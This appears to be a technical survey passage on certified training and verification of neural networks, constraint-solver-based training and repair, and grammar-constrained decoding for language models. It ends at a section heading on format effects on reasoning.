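Training on L_IBP alone from the start is unstable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the original remedy, which mixes it with the ordinary loss L:

κ · L + (1 − κ) · L_IBP

The weight κ falls from 1 to 0 while the radius grows from zero to its full size, so the network first learns to classify and then to meet the specification provably.

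SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions, computes the interval loss over a smaller box:

L_SABR = L_IBP over all inputs within τ · ε of x\*

An attack chooses the centre x\* within (1 − τ) · ε of x, so the small box stays inside the full region. With τ = 1 this is plain IBP, and with τ = 0 it is adversarial training. A smaller box gives narrower intervals, but the loss is then no longer a sound bound on the worst case, as *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) points out. Later proofs are still sound because the verifier checks the full region.

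MTL-IBP mixes the upper and lower bounds directly:

α · L_IBP + (1 − α) · L_adv

With α = 0.5, the loss in the three-class example is 0.63, but in practice α is often much smaller. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 in a closely related loss. As α fell, standard accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the networks became too hard to verify. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, describes the same pattern for SABR and MTL-IBP. As with the fixed penalties discussed earlier, developers have to tune the trade-off that these weights set.

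### The networks of the 2026 competition

The verification competition included 60 queries about six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report how these networks did on their full test sets of 10,000 images, with the verifier α,β-CROWN allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of slightly larger photographs. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives the highest robust accuracy the network could have.

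| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard | Certified | Undecided | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
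| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The best ordinarily trained networks have classified more than 99 percent of CIFAR-10's test images correctly since about 2020. They are much larger than the certified networks and were trained on many more images, so certification explains only part of the 16-point gap at 2/255. Still, a developer who needs proofs at 8/255 has to accept a network that misclassifies more than 40 percent of ordinary images.

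At 2/255 the wide network has clearly lower certified accuracy, but it could still be more robust, depending on how many of the undecided images are robust. If the same share of them is robust in both networks, the wide one is more robust whenever that share exceeds 74 percent. The ranges of possible robust accuracy also overlap in the other two pairs. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as the network, so a network can score lower just because it is harder to analyse.

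More computing time could settle some of these cases, but the 2,994 undecided images alone took about 830 hours. Ladner and colleagues warn that better training has limited practical value if establishing the guarantees takes too much computation.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Papers on certified training usually report one setting for each method. If one method has higher standard accuracy and another has higher certified accuracy, readers can't tell which is better, and either might be better on both after more tuning. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared the methods' whole trade-off curves. A setting is on the curve if no other setting of the same method improves one accuracy without reducing the other.

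For each method and radius, an automated search used 300 training runs to vary the mixing weights, the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the radius used in training and other settings. The table compares earlier published results on CIFAR-10 with similar points on the new curves, giving standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second. CROWN-IBP is an older method that uses intervals inside the network and tighter linear bounds for the output.

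| Radius | Method | Published | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 71.40% / 55.54% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 76.78% / 59.86% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 79.95% / 63.99% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% / 33.38% | 55.11% / 33.77% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
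| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 55.29% / 34.49% |

The older methods gained a lot from tuning. IBP often improved when the ordinary loss was given more weight than in recent papers. At a perturbation size of 2/255, SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 8.9 points to 4.3. At 8/255, retuned IBP did about as well as the published version of SABR. *Certified Training* (2022), which introduced SABR, had reported that SABR beat all existing methods on all common benchmarks in both standard and certified accuracy.

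Newer methods did improve on IBP at the smaller radius, where retuned SABR still led it by about 10 points in standard accuracy and 9 in certified accuracy. SABR was generally better for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy, but the difference was small. At 8/255, each of the four methods was best on some part of the combined curve, and certified accuracy had hardly improved since IBP.

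All these figures are probably too optimistic. Researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that their results would be comparable. When they tuned on separate validation images instead, the curves on the test set were worse in almost every case. Some of the drop may be due to having fewer images to learn from, since the validation images came from the training set. Retraining with different random seeds also shifted results by up to about half a point, more than many published improvements.

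Tuning also complicates comparisons of newer methods that use distillation, in which a network learns to imitate a teacher network. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, keeps the network's internal signals close to those of an adversarially trained teacher. It had a standard accuracy of 81.55 percent and a certified accuracy of 64.60 percent at 2/255. Melis and colleagues instead train the network so that its predictions under attack match the teacher's predictions on the unchanged image, which gave 79.21 and 65.08 percent. When they trained CC-Dist with settings chosen for their own method, its certified accuracy was 59.80 percent. The competition's normal-width network, which has no teacher, has higher standard and certified accuracy than all of these networks.

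Long time limits may not be necessary for comparing methods. Kaulen and colleagues found the same CIFAR-10 curves when they cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, this reduced verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They suggest that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of raising time limits to verify a few more images.

### The price of being provable

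Robustness and provability can each reduce accuracy, and De Palma's results help separate the two effects. In the table, adversarial training aimed to make networks resist attacks, while certified training also aimed to make them easy to verify. All four networks have the same design. The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images.

| Radius | Training | Standard | Correct under attack | Certified |
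|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The certified networks had standard accuracy about 7 points lower than the adversarially trained ones at a radius of 2/255, and 23 points lower at 8/255. Their accuracy under attack was also slightly lower. Raising the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered standard accuracy by 26 points for the certified networks and 10 points for the adversarially trained ones. The 10-point drop is a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost to the extra robustness without proofs.

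Because the attacks may have missed some changes that break the rule, the adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 could be anywhere from 0 to 41.62 percent, whereas the certified network's is at least about 36 percent. The comparison shows how much accuracy is given up to get a proof, but it does not prove that the two networks are equally robust.

Much of this loss of accuracy seems to come from the loose interval bounds. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measured how close a network's intervals are to its true range of outputs. Training on intervals brings the two closer, but the restrictions needed to make them very close severely reduce standard accuracy, and robustness generally does not require intervals that tight. This helps explain why SABR, which can work with looser intervals, does better than plain IBP.

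Training with tighter bounds has often produced worse networks. Melis and colleagues cite research that attributes this to a loss that changes abruptly as the weights change, which makes gradient descent less effective. But the retuned results suggest that tighter bounds don't always make networks worse. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds for the output, beat plain IBP by 5 points in standard accuracy and 4 in certified accuracy.

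A different network design can also avoid some of the loss in accuracy. In SortNet, no score can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If the correct class leads by more than 2ε, no allowed change can alter the answer, so the proof takes a single subtraction. At 8/255, SortNet reaches 40.39 percent certified accuracy and 54.84 percent standard accuracy. Networks trained with interval bounds have stayed near 35 or 36 percent certified accuracy, so their limit at this radius comes from the method rather than the specification. But at 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94 percent, well below theirs.

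### Must robustness reduce accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the specification itself can reduce accuracy, using artificial data with two equally common classes, A and B. One input is 1 for A and −1 for B in 90 percent of cases, and the reverse in the rest. Another 900 inputs average 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1.

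The mean of the 900 weak inputs has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign gives the right class 99.9 percent of the time. But an attacker who can change every input by 0.2 can reverse the sign almost every time. The attacker can also make the weak inputs look the same for both classes, so no classifier can be right more than 90 percent of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the first input reaches this limit, but its standard accuracy is about 10 points lower than that of a classifier that uses the mean.

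In this example, a small change can turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. Photographs seem different, because people would classify them the same way if every colour value changed by 2. If every pair of possible images from different classes differs by more than 2ε in at least one colour value, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It gives each input the class of the nearest possible image. If each colour value changes by at most ε, the changed image is within ε of the original but more than ε from every image of another class. Training may not be able to find this classifier, but the specification itself would not reduce accuracy.

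Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that real classes do overlap. The Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier, is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class. They model robustness by spreading each image's label evenly over its neighbourhood, and prove that this never reduces the Bayes error. On one artificial dataset, the Bayes error rose from 5.39 to 9.66 percent. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they estimate that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49 percent, and the best published result they knew of was 62.84 percent.

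Zhang and Sun acknowledge the objection that classes in real datasets may be well separated. They reply that photographs lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10's images. Such disagreement limits standard accuracy too, so it cannot explain why robust accuracy is so much lower. Zhang and Sun estimate the ordinary Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images at only 3.1 to 5.2 percent, and even this looks too high for CIFAR-10, since the best networks misclassify less than 1 percent of its test images.

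Most of the estimated loss therefore comes from overlap between neighbourhoods, which is very hard to measure. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which replaces each known image with a smooth cloud of probability. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with so many dimensions the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on how wide the clouds are.

The formula for the ceiling can also give a number that is too low, even when the classes are known exactly, because it applies the radius twice. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, 0 in class A and 2.5 in class B, and the radius is 1. A classifier that switches from A to B at 1.25 is always correct and robust. The formula first uses the radius to spread the inputs over the ranges from −1 to 1 and from 1.5 to 3.5. It then uses the radius again, counting every point within 1 of both ranges as lost. The lost points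 run from 0.5 to 2 and include a quarter of each range, so the formula gives a ceiling of 75 percent when the true maximum is 100 percent.

The competition's normal-width network has a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent at 2/255, close to the proposed ceiling of 67.49 percent for CIFAR-10. If the network is robust on more than 22 percent of its undecided images, its robust accuracy on the test set is above that ceiling. The wide network would exceed the ceiling if it were robust on just over half of its undecided images.

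## Training with a constraint solver in the loop

Certified training makes a later proof more likely to succeed, but the finished network may still break the rule. Goyal and colleagues developed two methods that use a constraint solver during training so that the resulting predictor obeys the rule. SaDe (satisfiability descent) trains linear models, and DeepSaDe extends the approach to neural networks. The developer writes the rule as a logical formula, so both methods can handle output limits, if-then rules and rules about combinations of outputs.

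### Hard and soft constraints

A constraint solver looks for values of unknown quantities that satisfy a set of formulas. In SaDe, the unknowns are the predictor's weights. The rule is a hard constraint, which the weights must satisfy. Fit to the data enters as soft constraints, and the solver satisfies as many of these as it can. For a training example with the true value y, a soft constraint has the form

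y − e ≤ f(x) ≤ y + e

Using several values of e for each example rewards predictions that are closer to the label. For a yes-or-no label, the soft constraints require the score to be above some threshold if the label is yes and below the negative of that threshold if it is no.

The rule covers infinitely many inputs, so the solver has to turn it into conditions on the weights. Suppose f(x) = ax + b, and f(x) must not exceed 1 for any x between 0 and 1. A straight line is highest at one end of the range, so the rule is equivalent to b ≤ 1 and a + b ≤ 1.

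Solving the whole problem at once became too slow beyond a few dozen training examples. SaDe therefore works through the data in small batches and searches for new weights only in a small box next to the current ones. The gradient of the loss determines which side of each current weight the box lies on, and a step size sets its width.

In the example, suppose the current weights are a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and a batch contains the outcomes 0.8 at x = 0.5 and 1.2 at x = 1. Both predictions are too low, so gradient descent would raise both weights. With a step size of 0.1, the solver can choose a between 0.5 and 0.6 and b between 0.4 and 0.5. Setting both weights to their maximum would break the rule, because f(1) would be 1.1. The solver could return a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, which satisfy the rule and give a prediction within 0.1 of the first outcome. No permitted weights give a prediction within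 0.1 of the second.

If the solver finds no permitted weights in the box within five seconds, SaDe tries the opposite direction with the next batch. At the end, it returns the lowest-loss weights the solver found.

### From the last layer to the whole network

Current solvers cannot handle these formulas for a whole neural network. DeepSaDe avoids the problem by giving the solver only the last layer, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. Each training step has five parts:

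1. Interval bounds, computed from the input box, give a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the last hidden layer.
2. Training tries several points along the ordinary gradient step for the last layer's weights, starting with the furthest. It keeps the first point at which the rule holds for all hidden values within the limits.
3. If no point passes, the solver searches a box next to the current weights, as in SaDe.
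4. Training tests the network on validation data and saves it if it is the best so far.
5. Gradient descent changes the earlier layers.

Every input in the box produces hidden values within the limits, so a last layer that obeys the rule for all values within the limits obeys it for all these inputs. Training saves the network before the fifth part runs, because that part changes the hidden values and can undo the guarantee. If the rule involves an input, such as a household's income, an extra connection copies that input unchanged to the last hidden layer.

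One drawback of the method is that the solver also rejects some networks that obey the rule, because interval bounds do not account for how the hidden units depend on each other. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are very wide and suggest improving the method with tighter bounds.

By default, the input box spans only the range of the training data. A guarantee that spending stays within income therefore does not cover households that earn less than any in the data, even though the limit is tightest for them.

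### Constraint accuracy and the adversity index

Goyal and colleagues measured constraint satisfaction in two ways. Constraint accuracy is the percentage of instances whose prediction satisfies the constraint. The adversity index is the share of instances that have a counterexample nearby, meaning an input whose prediction violates the constraint and that differs from the instance by at most δ in every feature. They scaled all features to run from 0 to 1, set δ to 0.1 and used the verifier Marabou to search for counterexamples. An index of 0 does not prove that the constraint holds for every input in that range, because a counterexample could lie further than δ from every instance.

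They tested DeepSaDe on five tasks:

- **Household expenses:** predict five expenses from 13 features. The total must not exceed income, and spending on going out must not exceed 5 percent of income.
- **Loans:** approve or refuse an application. Anyone with no credit history and an income below $5,000 must be refused.
- **Music:** assign a song to one of five genres. A Beatles song must be classified as rock or pop.
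- **Digits:** name the digits that occur in four handwritten images. The named digits must add up to more than 10.
- **Sushi:** predict how a person ranks four types of sushi from their ranking of six others. The output must be a valid ranking.

The first table covers three tasks. One of its two named penalties, semantic loss, uses the probability that an answer drawn from the network's output obeys the rule. The other translates the logical formula into arithmetic.

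| Task | Training | Constraint accuracy | Adversity index | Squared error or accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses | DeepSaDe | 100% | 0 | 38.36 | 102,341 |
| Expenses | Hinge penalty | 93.5% | 0.97 | 30.50 | 227 |
| Loans | DeepSaDe | 100% | 0 | 80.04% | 447 |
| Loans | Semantic loss | 100% | 0.002 | 80.17% | 45 |
| Loans | Arithmetic penalty | 100% | 0.002 | 80.04% | 45 |
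| Music | DeepSaDe | 100% | 0 | 80.11% | 6,580 |
| Music | Semantic loss | 99.97% | 0.42 | 82.53% | 101 |
| Music | Arithmetic penalty | 99.97% | 0.29 | 76.51% | 196 |

The differences in accuracy on loans and music are not statistically significant. On expenses, the penalty-trained network satisfied the rules for 93.5 percent of instances but had counterexamples near 97 percent of them. Constraint accuracy checks only the instance itself, so a network can score well even if it violates the rules at nearby inputs.

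Some of those counterexamples may be unrealistic. Goyal and colleagues argue that 0.1 is small because two households differ by 0.75 on average, but that average counts only the feature on which each pair differs most. If a few households earn far more than the rest, a tenth of the income range could exceed a typical household's income.

For digits and sushi, the network gives several yes-or-no answers at once. The second table shows how often all the answers were right and how often each individual answer was right.

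| Task | Training | Constraint accuracy | Whole answers right | Single labels right | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepSaDe | 100% | 6.62% | 78.52% | 227,928 |
| Digits | Unconstrained | 88.00% | 23.94% | 85.81% | 3,215 |
| Sushi | DeepSaDe | 100% | 11.08% | 67.17% | 17,586 |
| Sushi | Unconstrained | 0.04% | 0.01% | 75.69% | 48 |
| Sushi | Semantic loss | 100% | 4.06% | 63.16% | 298 |

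DeepSaDe took 28 hours to train on expenses and 63 hours on digits, although none of its networks had more than 50 units in a hidden layer. Goyal and colleagues argue that a week of training is acceptable if it makes an autonomous vehicle safe, and they expect better solvers to shorten training.

All the true answers in the digit task obey the rule, so a predictor could obey it and still be perfectly accurate. The drop from 23.94 to 6.62 percent therefore comes from the method, and the wide intervals may be responsible. A network can easily satisfy the rule for every possible image by always naming the same two large digits, but one that always named 8 and 9 could be completely right at most 12 percent of the time. Goyal and colleagues do not report whether their network did this.

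The unconstrained network was also inaccurate, whereas other networks correctly classify more than 99 percent of single digits in this collection. Good image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which DeepSaDe does not yet support, so the experiment does not show how much the rule would reduce the accuracy of a good digit classifier.

### Single labels and whole rankings

The sushi network has 16 yes-or-no outputs, one for each combination of a sushi type and a position in the ranking. A valid ranking has four yeses and 12 noes, so predicting no every time gets 75 percent of the labels right without producing a ranking. The unconstrained network got 75.69 percent of the labels right and almost never produced a valid ranking.

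This follows from scoring each label separately. If a type has a 40 percent chance of being first, the better answer to whether it is first is "no". When every probability is below 50 percent, the best answer to all 16 questions is "no". *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) likewise warns that this score favours networks that treat labels as independent.

Picking one of the 24 valid rankings at random gets 62.5 percent of the labels right on average, and the whole ranking right 4.2 percent of the time. The network trained with semantic loss did about as well, whereas DeepSaDe did clearly better. DeepSaDe is therefore a better choice for a user who needs a ranking than either the semantic-loss network or the unconstrained one, although the unconstrained network has the highest single-label score.

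The penalty did poorly partly because Goyal and colleagues chose the smallest weight that gave the fewest violations on validation data, regardless of the effect on accuracy. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017), which introduced both this penalty and the sushi task, reported that 13.59 percent of whole rankings were correct but only 55.28 percent of outputs were valid.

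A network can guarantee valid outputs without giving up that accuracy. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers* describes an output layer that assigns zero probability to every invalid answer. A network with this layer predicted 20.8 percent of rankings entirely correctly, and all its outputs were valid. The comparison is rough because the papers use different networks and data splits, but the gap suggests that DeepSaDe's 11.08 percent is well below what a constrained network can achieve. However, the layer works only for rules about yes-or-no labels, not for numerical outputs such as expenses.

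### Scoring only records that obey the rule

Of the 41,417 household records, 35,317 break at least one of the two expense rules. Goyal and colleagues trained on both compliant and non-compliant records but measured error only on the compliant ones, about 15 percent of the total. They left the others out of the error measurement because a predictor must not reproduce an answer that breaks the rules, and nobody knows what it should predict instead.

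The rules allow the true answer on every scored record, so they force no error there, and the comparison leaves out the loss of accuracy that the specification causes. The figures of 30.50 and 38.36 exclude the constrained forecasts' error on the other 85 percent of households. This omission hides most of the loss if the forecasts are meant to describe what households spend, but it matters much less if they are meant to recommend a budget.

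With this scoring, correcting the outputs of an ordinary network would beat DeepSaDe on two of the tasks. The expense rules are linear constraints, and the correct answers used for scoring satisfy them, so moving each forecast to the nearest one that satisfies them cannot raise the squared error. Correcting the penalty-trained network's forecasts would guarantee both rules with an error of at most 30.50, and the guarantee would also hold for inputs outside the input box.

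For digits, a program could search all 1,024 possible answers and replace an invalid prediction with the valid answer the network rates highest. An invalid answer is always wrong on these records, so the correction would leave at least 23.94 percent of whole answers right.

Goyal and colleagues tested corrections of this kind in *SaDe*, with linear models. The corrected model was 82.97 percent accurate on the music task and 78.54 percent on the loan task, compared with 80.76 and 78.03 percent for SaDe. They concede that SaDe had no advantage on these two tasks. They left corrections out of the DeepSaDe experiments because a correction needs a known way to fix each prediction, and a household's expenses can be reduced in many ways. For linear limits, one can choose the closest permitted prediction. Correcting one output at a time still fails for rules that compare the predictions for two inputs,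 such as monotonicity. SaDe's formulas can express monotonicity, but none of the five tasks includes it.

### Retraining on counterexamples

A developer can also use a verifier to guide ordinary training. After each round, the verifier looks for counterexamples, and the next round trains the network to obey the rule at those inputs. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) found that such retraining improved prediction quality but did not guarantee monotonicity.

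Its method, COMET, therefore also replaces each prediction with a monotone envelope. If insulin must never raise predicted glucose, one such envelope is the lowest forecast at the chosen dose or any smaller one. For example, if the forecast is 150 mg/dL at 1 unit and 160 at 2 units, the envelope at 2 units is at most 150. The envelope can never rise with the dose, because a larger dose only adds forecasts to the set from which the lowest is chosen. The drawback is that each prediction requires a search over other inputs.

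Each round of repair can remove all known counterexamples and still create new ones, so the process may never end. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves that it ends for some simpler models and gives a general setting in which it does not. The paper leaves the question open for neural networks, though common verifiers worked well in its experiments.

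Training can also use the full set of outputs that a network can produce, instead of single counterexamples. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes this set exactly and uses its overlap with the unsafe region to adjust the weights. The method works only for fully connected ReLU networks, and it cannot determine whether a problem has a solution.

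*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which cites DeepSaDe, trains controllers for systems with random disturbances, together with networks that certify their safety. One of its two methods divides the input space into pieces, which requires too much computation when there are many dimensions. The other trains on sampled scenarios and works with up to ten dimensions, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

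### Provable repair

Repair methods start from a trained network and try to change it as little as possible. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear on each of many flat-sided regions of its input space. A linear function is largest at a corner of such a region, so an upper limit that holds at every corner holds throughout. The method changes the network's outputs without moving the regions, so it only has to check finitely many points. That number can still be large, since even a box in a 20-dimensional input space has about a million corners.

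*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between gradient descent and a solver, much as DeepSaDe does. Changing a protected attribute, such as gender, race or age, must not change a prediction. Gradient descent first brings the hidden values for different versions of the same person closer together. A solver then finds the smallest change to the last layer that provably gives all versions of each person in a chosen group the same prediction.

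Networks were repaired for nine combinations of dataset and attribute, using 100 people each time. No violations remained for those 100, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.27 percentage points. Each repair took about 18 seconds. Across the full datasets, the average share of people whose prediction could change fell from 10.56 to 0.43 percent. Some violations remained because the guarantee covers only the people used in the repair, while DeepSaDe's covers the whole input box.

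Ma and colleagues also tried giving the solver simple intervals for the hidden values, like those in DeepSaDe. The solver then had to change the last layer more than with linear bounds, and the repaired networks were less accurate. This supports the idea that tighter bounds would improve DeepSaDe.

A developer can also leave the network unchanged and override it where the proof fails. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies this approach for aircraft collision avoidance, where networks replace large lookup tables. The verifier checks the network on one box of inputs at a time. If it cannot confirm the required property for a box, the system stores the original table entries for that box and uses them instead. The guarantee therefore requires more memory for each unconfirmed box.

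### Repairing a controller several steps earlier

When a predictor controls a machine, the wrong output may come long before the accident. Once a car is going too fast to stop in time, no action is safe, so a repair has to change an earlier action. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called ReachECO, which applies to controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and choose one action for each cell.

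The verifier computes all the states the machine might reach at each step. If some are unsafe, ReachECO searches for other actions that would keep the machine safe, going back one step at a time until it finds them. A solver then picks a single action for each cell so that all the repairs work together, while staying close to the original controller. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO certifies is safe, provided the model of the machine is correct. They also prove that the search ends, because the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite.

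One of Kresse and colleagues' controllers steered a simulated car through 1,000 test runs without any unsafe behaviour. That result gives 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 runs would be unsafe. The verifier found a possible violation after three steps, and ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The researchers could not tell whether the violation was a rare real failure or a result of loose bounds.

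In another task, a car had to avoid hitting the one in front. ReachECO repaired all five controllers, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Further training on simulated runs, without a verifier, made none of the controllers safe in every test. All these systems have few dimensions, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main remaining challenge.

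## Language models held to a formal grammar

A language model is a predictor that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write an answer, a program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The specification here is a formal grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are valid, and the model's answer must follow it for every prompt. Developers commonly require JSON, a text format built from named fields, because other software often has to read the answer. A JSON schema lists the fields an answer must contain and the type of value in each.

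### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding enforces a grammar while the model writes. At each step:

1. A parser reads the text so far and finds every token that could still lead to a valid string.
2. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is known as masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It draws a token. The model can stop only when the string is complete.

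Suppose a field in a loan application must be either true or false. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "true" 0.3, "false" 0.1 and everything else 0.1. Masking keeps only "true" and "false" and rescales their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25.

Like the correction layers for numerical outputs, the mask works on a trained model without retraining. It needs the probabilities of all tokens, which commercial services usually don't reveal, so several providers enforce JSON schemas on their own servers.

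Masking can save time. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared programs that enforce schemas. One, Guidance, skips the model wherever the grammar allows only one continuation. On a set of simple schemas, it took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints. Two other programs, Llamacpp and Outlines, took about 30.

### What the mask guarantees

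If the parser is correct, every finished output obeys the grammar. But developers limit the number of tokens, so a long answer can be cut off in the middle of a field. A decoder can prevent this by also masking any token after which the shortest valid ending would no longer fit. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) describes a decoder whose outputs stay valid under a token limit.

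The guarantee also depends on the software. Geng and colleagues tested 1,240 schemas from public code, each with 100 to 500 fields. The table shows how many schemas each program accepted and how often its output was valid for those schemas. Running out of time counted as a failure.

| Program | Schemas accepted | Valid outputs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 60% | 69% |
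| Llamacpp | 61% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 41% |
| Outlines | 47% | 6% |
| OpenAI's service | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's service used a different model from the others, but its high success rate is probably due in large part to rejecting schemas it could not enforce. XGrammar rejected fewer schemas but only partly enforced some that it accepted. In a separate test of 45 features of the schema language, XGrammar let through invalid data for 38 features and Guidance did so for one. Large schemas were still a problem a year later, when *ExtractBench* (2026) tried the schema modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on a 369-field schema for company filings and got no valid outputs.

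Output that follows a required format can still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced acceptable JSON more than 84 percent of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4 percent of the values correctly. In a test of three models, having the provider enforce the schema changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

### How masking distorts probabilities

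Masking can also make some valid outputs much more likely than they should be. Suppose every valid string has two tokens. The first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The second token is valid with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

Without constraints, the model writes a valid string starting with A in 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.9 percent of cases, and one starting with B in 0.1 · 0.9 = 9 percent. So among valid strings, 0.009/0.099 = 9.1 percent start with A. With masking, 90 percent do, because both A and B can begin a valid string and so the mask doesn't change the first step. If the first token is A, the mask then removes 99 percent of the probability and leaves only the few valid endings.

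In general, masking gives a valid string w the probability

P(w) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

where P(w) is its original probability and Zₜ is the total probability of the tokens that the mask leaves at step t. Strings starting with A become 100 times as likely, and strings starting with B only 1.11 times. Conditioning on validity would instead divide the probability of every valid string by the same number, 0.099.

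Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated this with a real model, Mixtral. They prompted it for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90 percent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. The share ending in 1 fell to 30 percent, because whenever the model began with 0, the mask forced it to write 00000.

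### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, which draws strings from the model without constraints, discarding each invalid string until one is valid. This gives exactly the right probabilities. It takes about ten attempts on average in the example with A and B, but far too many when valid strings are rare.

Park and colleagues use the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for the problem of sampling valid strings with the right probabilities. Let c be the probability that the model, continuing a given text without constraints, produces a valid string. The correct method multiplies each possible next token's probability by the value of c after that token is added, then rescales the products to sum to 1. In the example, A gets 0.9 · 0.01 and B gets 0.1 · 0.9, so A's probability after rescaling is 9.1 percent. Ordinary masking instead treats every nonzero c as 1.

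Computing c exactly is usually infeasible because it depends on all possible continuations. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with c = 1 everywhere and learns better values from its own samples. Suppose its first sample starts with A. The mask at the second step rules out 99 percent of the probability there, so ASAp lowers c for A to 0.01. A now has a weight of 0.009 and B a weight of 0.1, so the chance that the next sample starts with A drops from 90 to 8.3 percent. After a sample that starts with B, ASAp lowers c for B to 0.9, and the chance of A rises to the correct 9.1 percent.

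Park and colleagues prove that these estimates are never too low and that they converge to the true values. Convergence can be slow for long strings, and on some programming tasks 2,000 samples barely helped. ASAp's effect on correctness varied by task. In one task, 1,588 of its 2,000 programs were correct, compared with 12 from masking. In another, ASAp produced 69 correct programs and masking produced 363. ASAp was still far from the right distribution in that task, and the bias of masking happened to favour the most likely output.

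Later methods reduce this burden. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) allows some distortion to reduce resampling. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which proposes random changes to an output and accepts or rejects them so that the outputs approach the right distribution. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) computes the exact chance of a valid ending for some simple grammars.

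Another option is to train the model to fit the grammar, so that the mask has less to remove. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than the original models when both used masking and always took the most likely permitted token. Decoding took no extra time.

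### The claim that formats hurt reasoning

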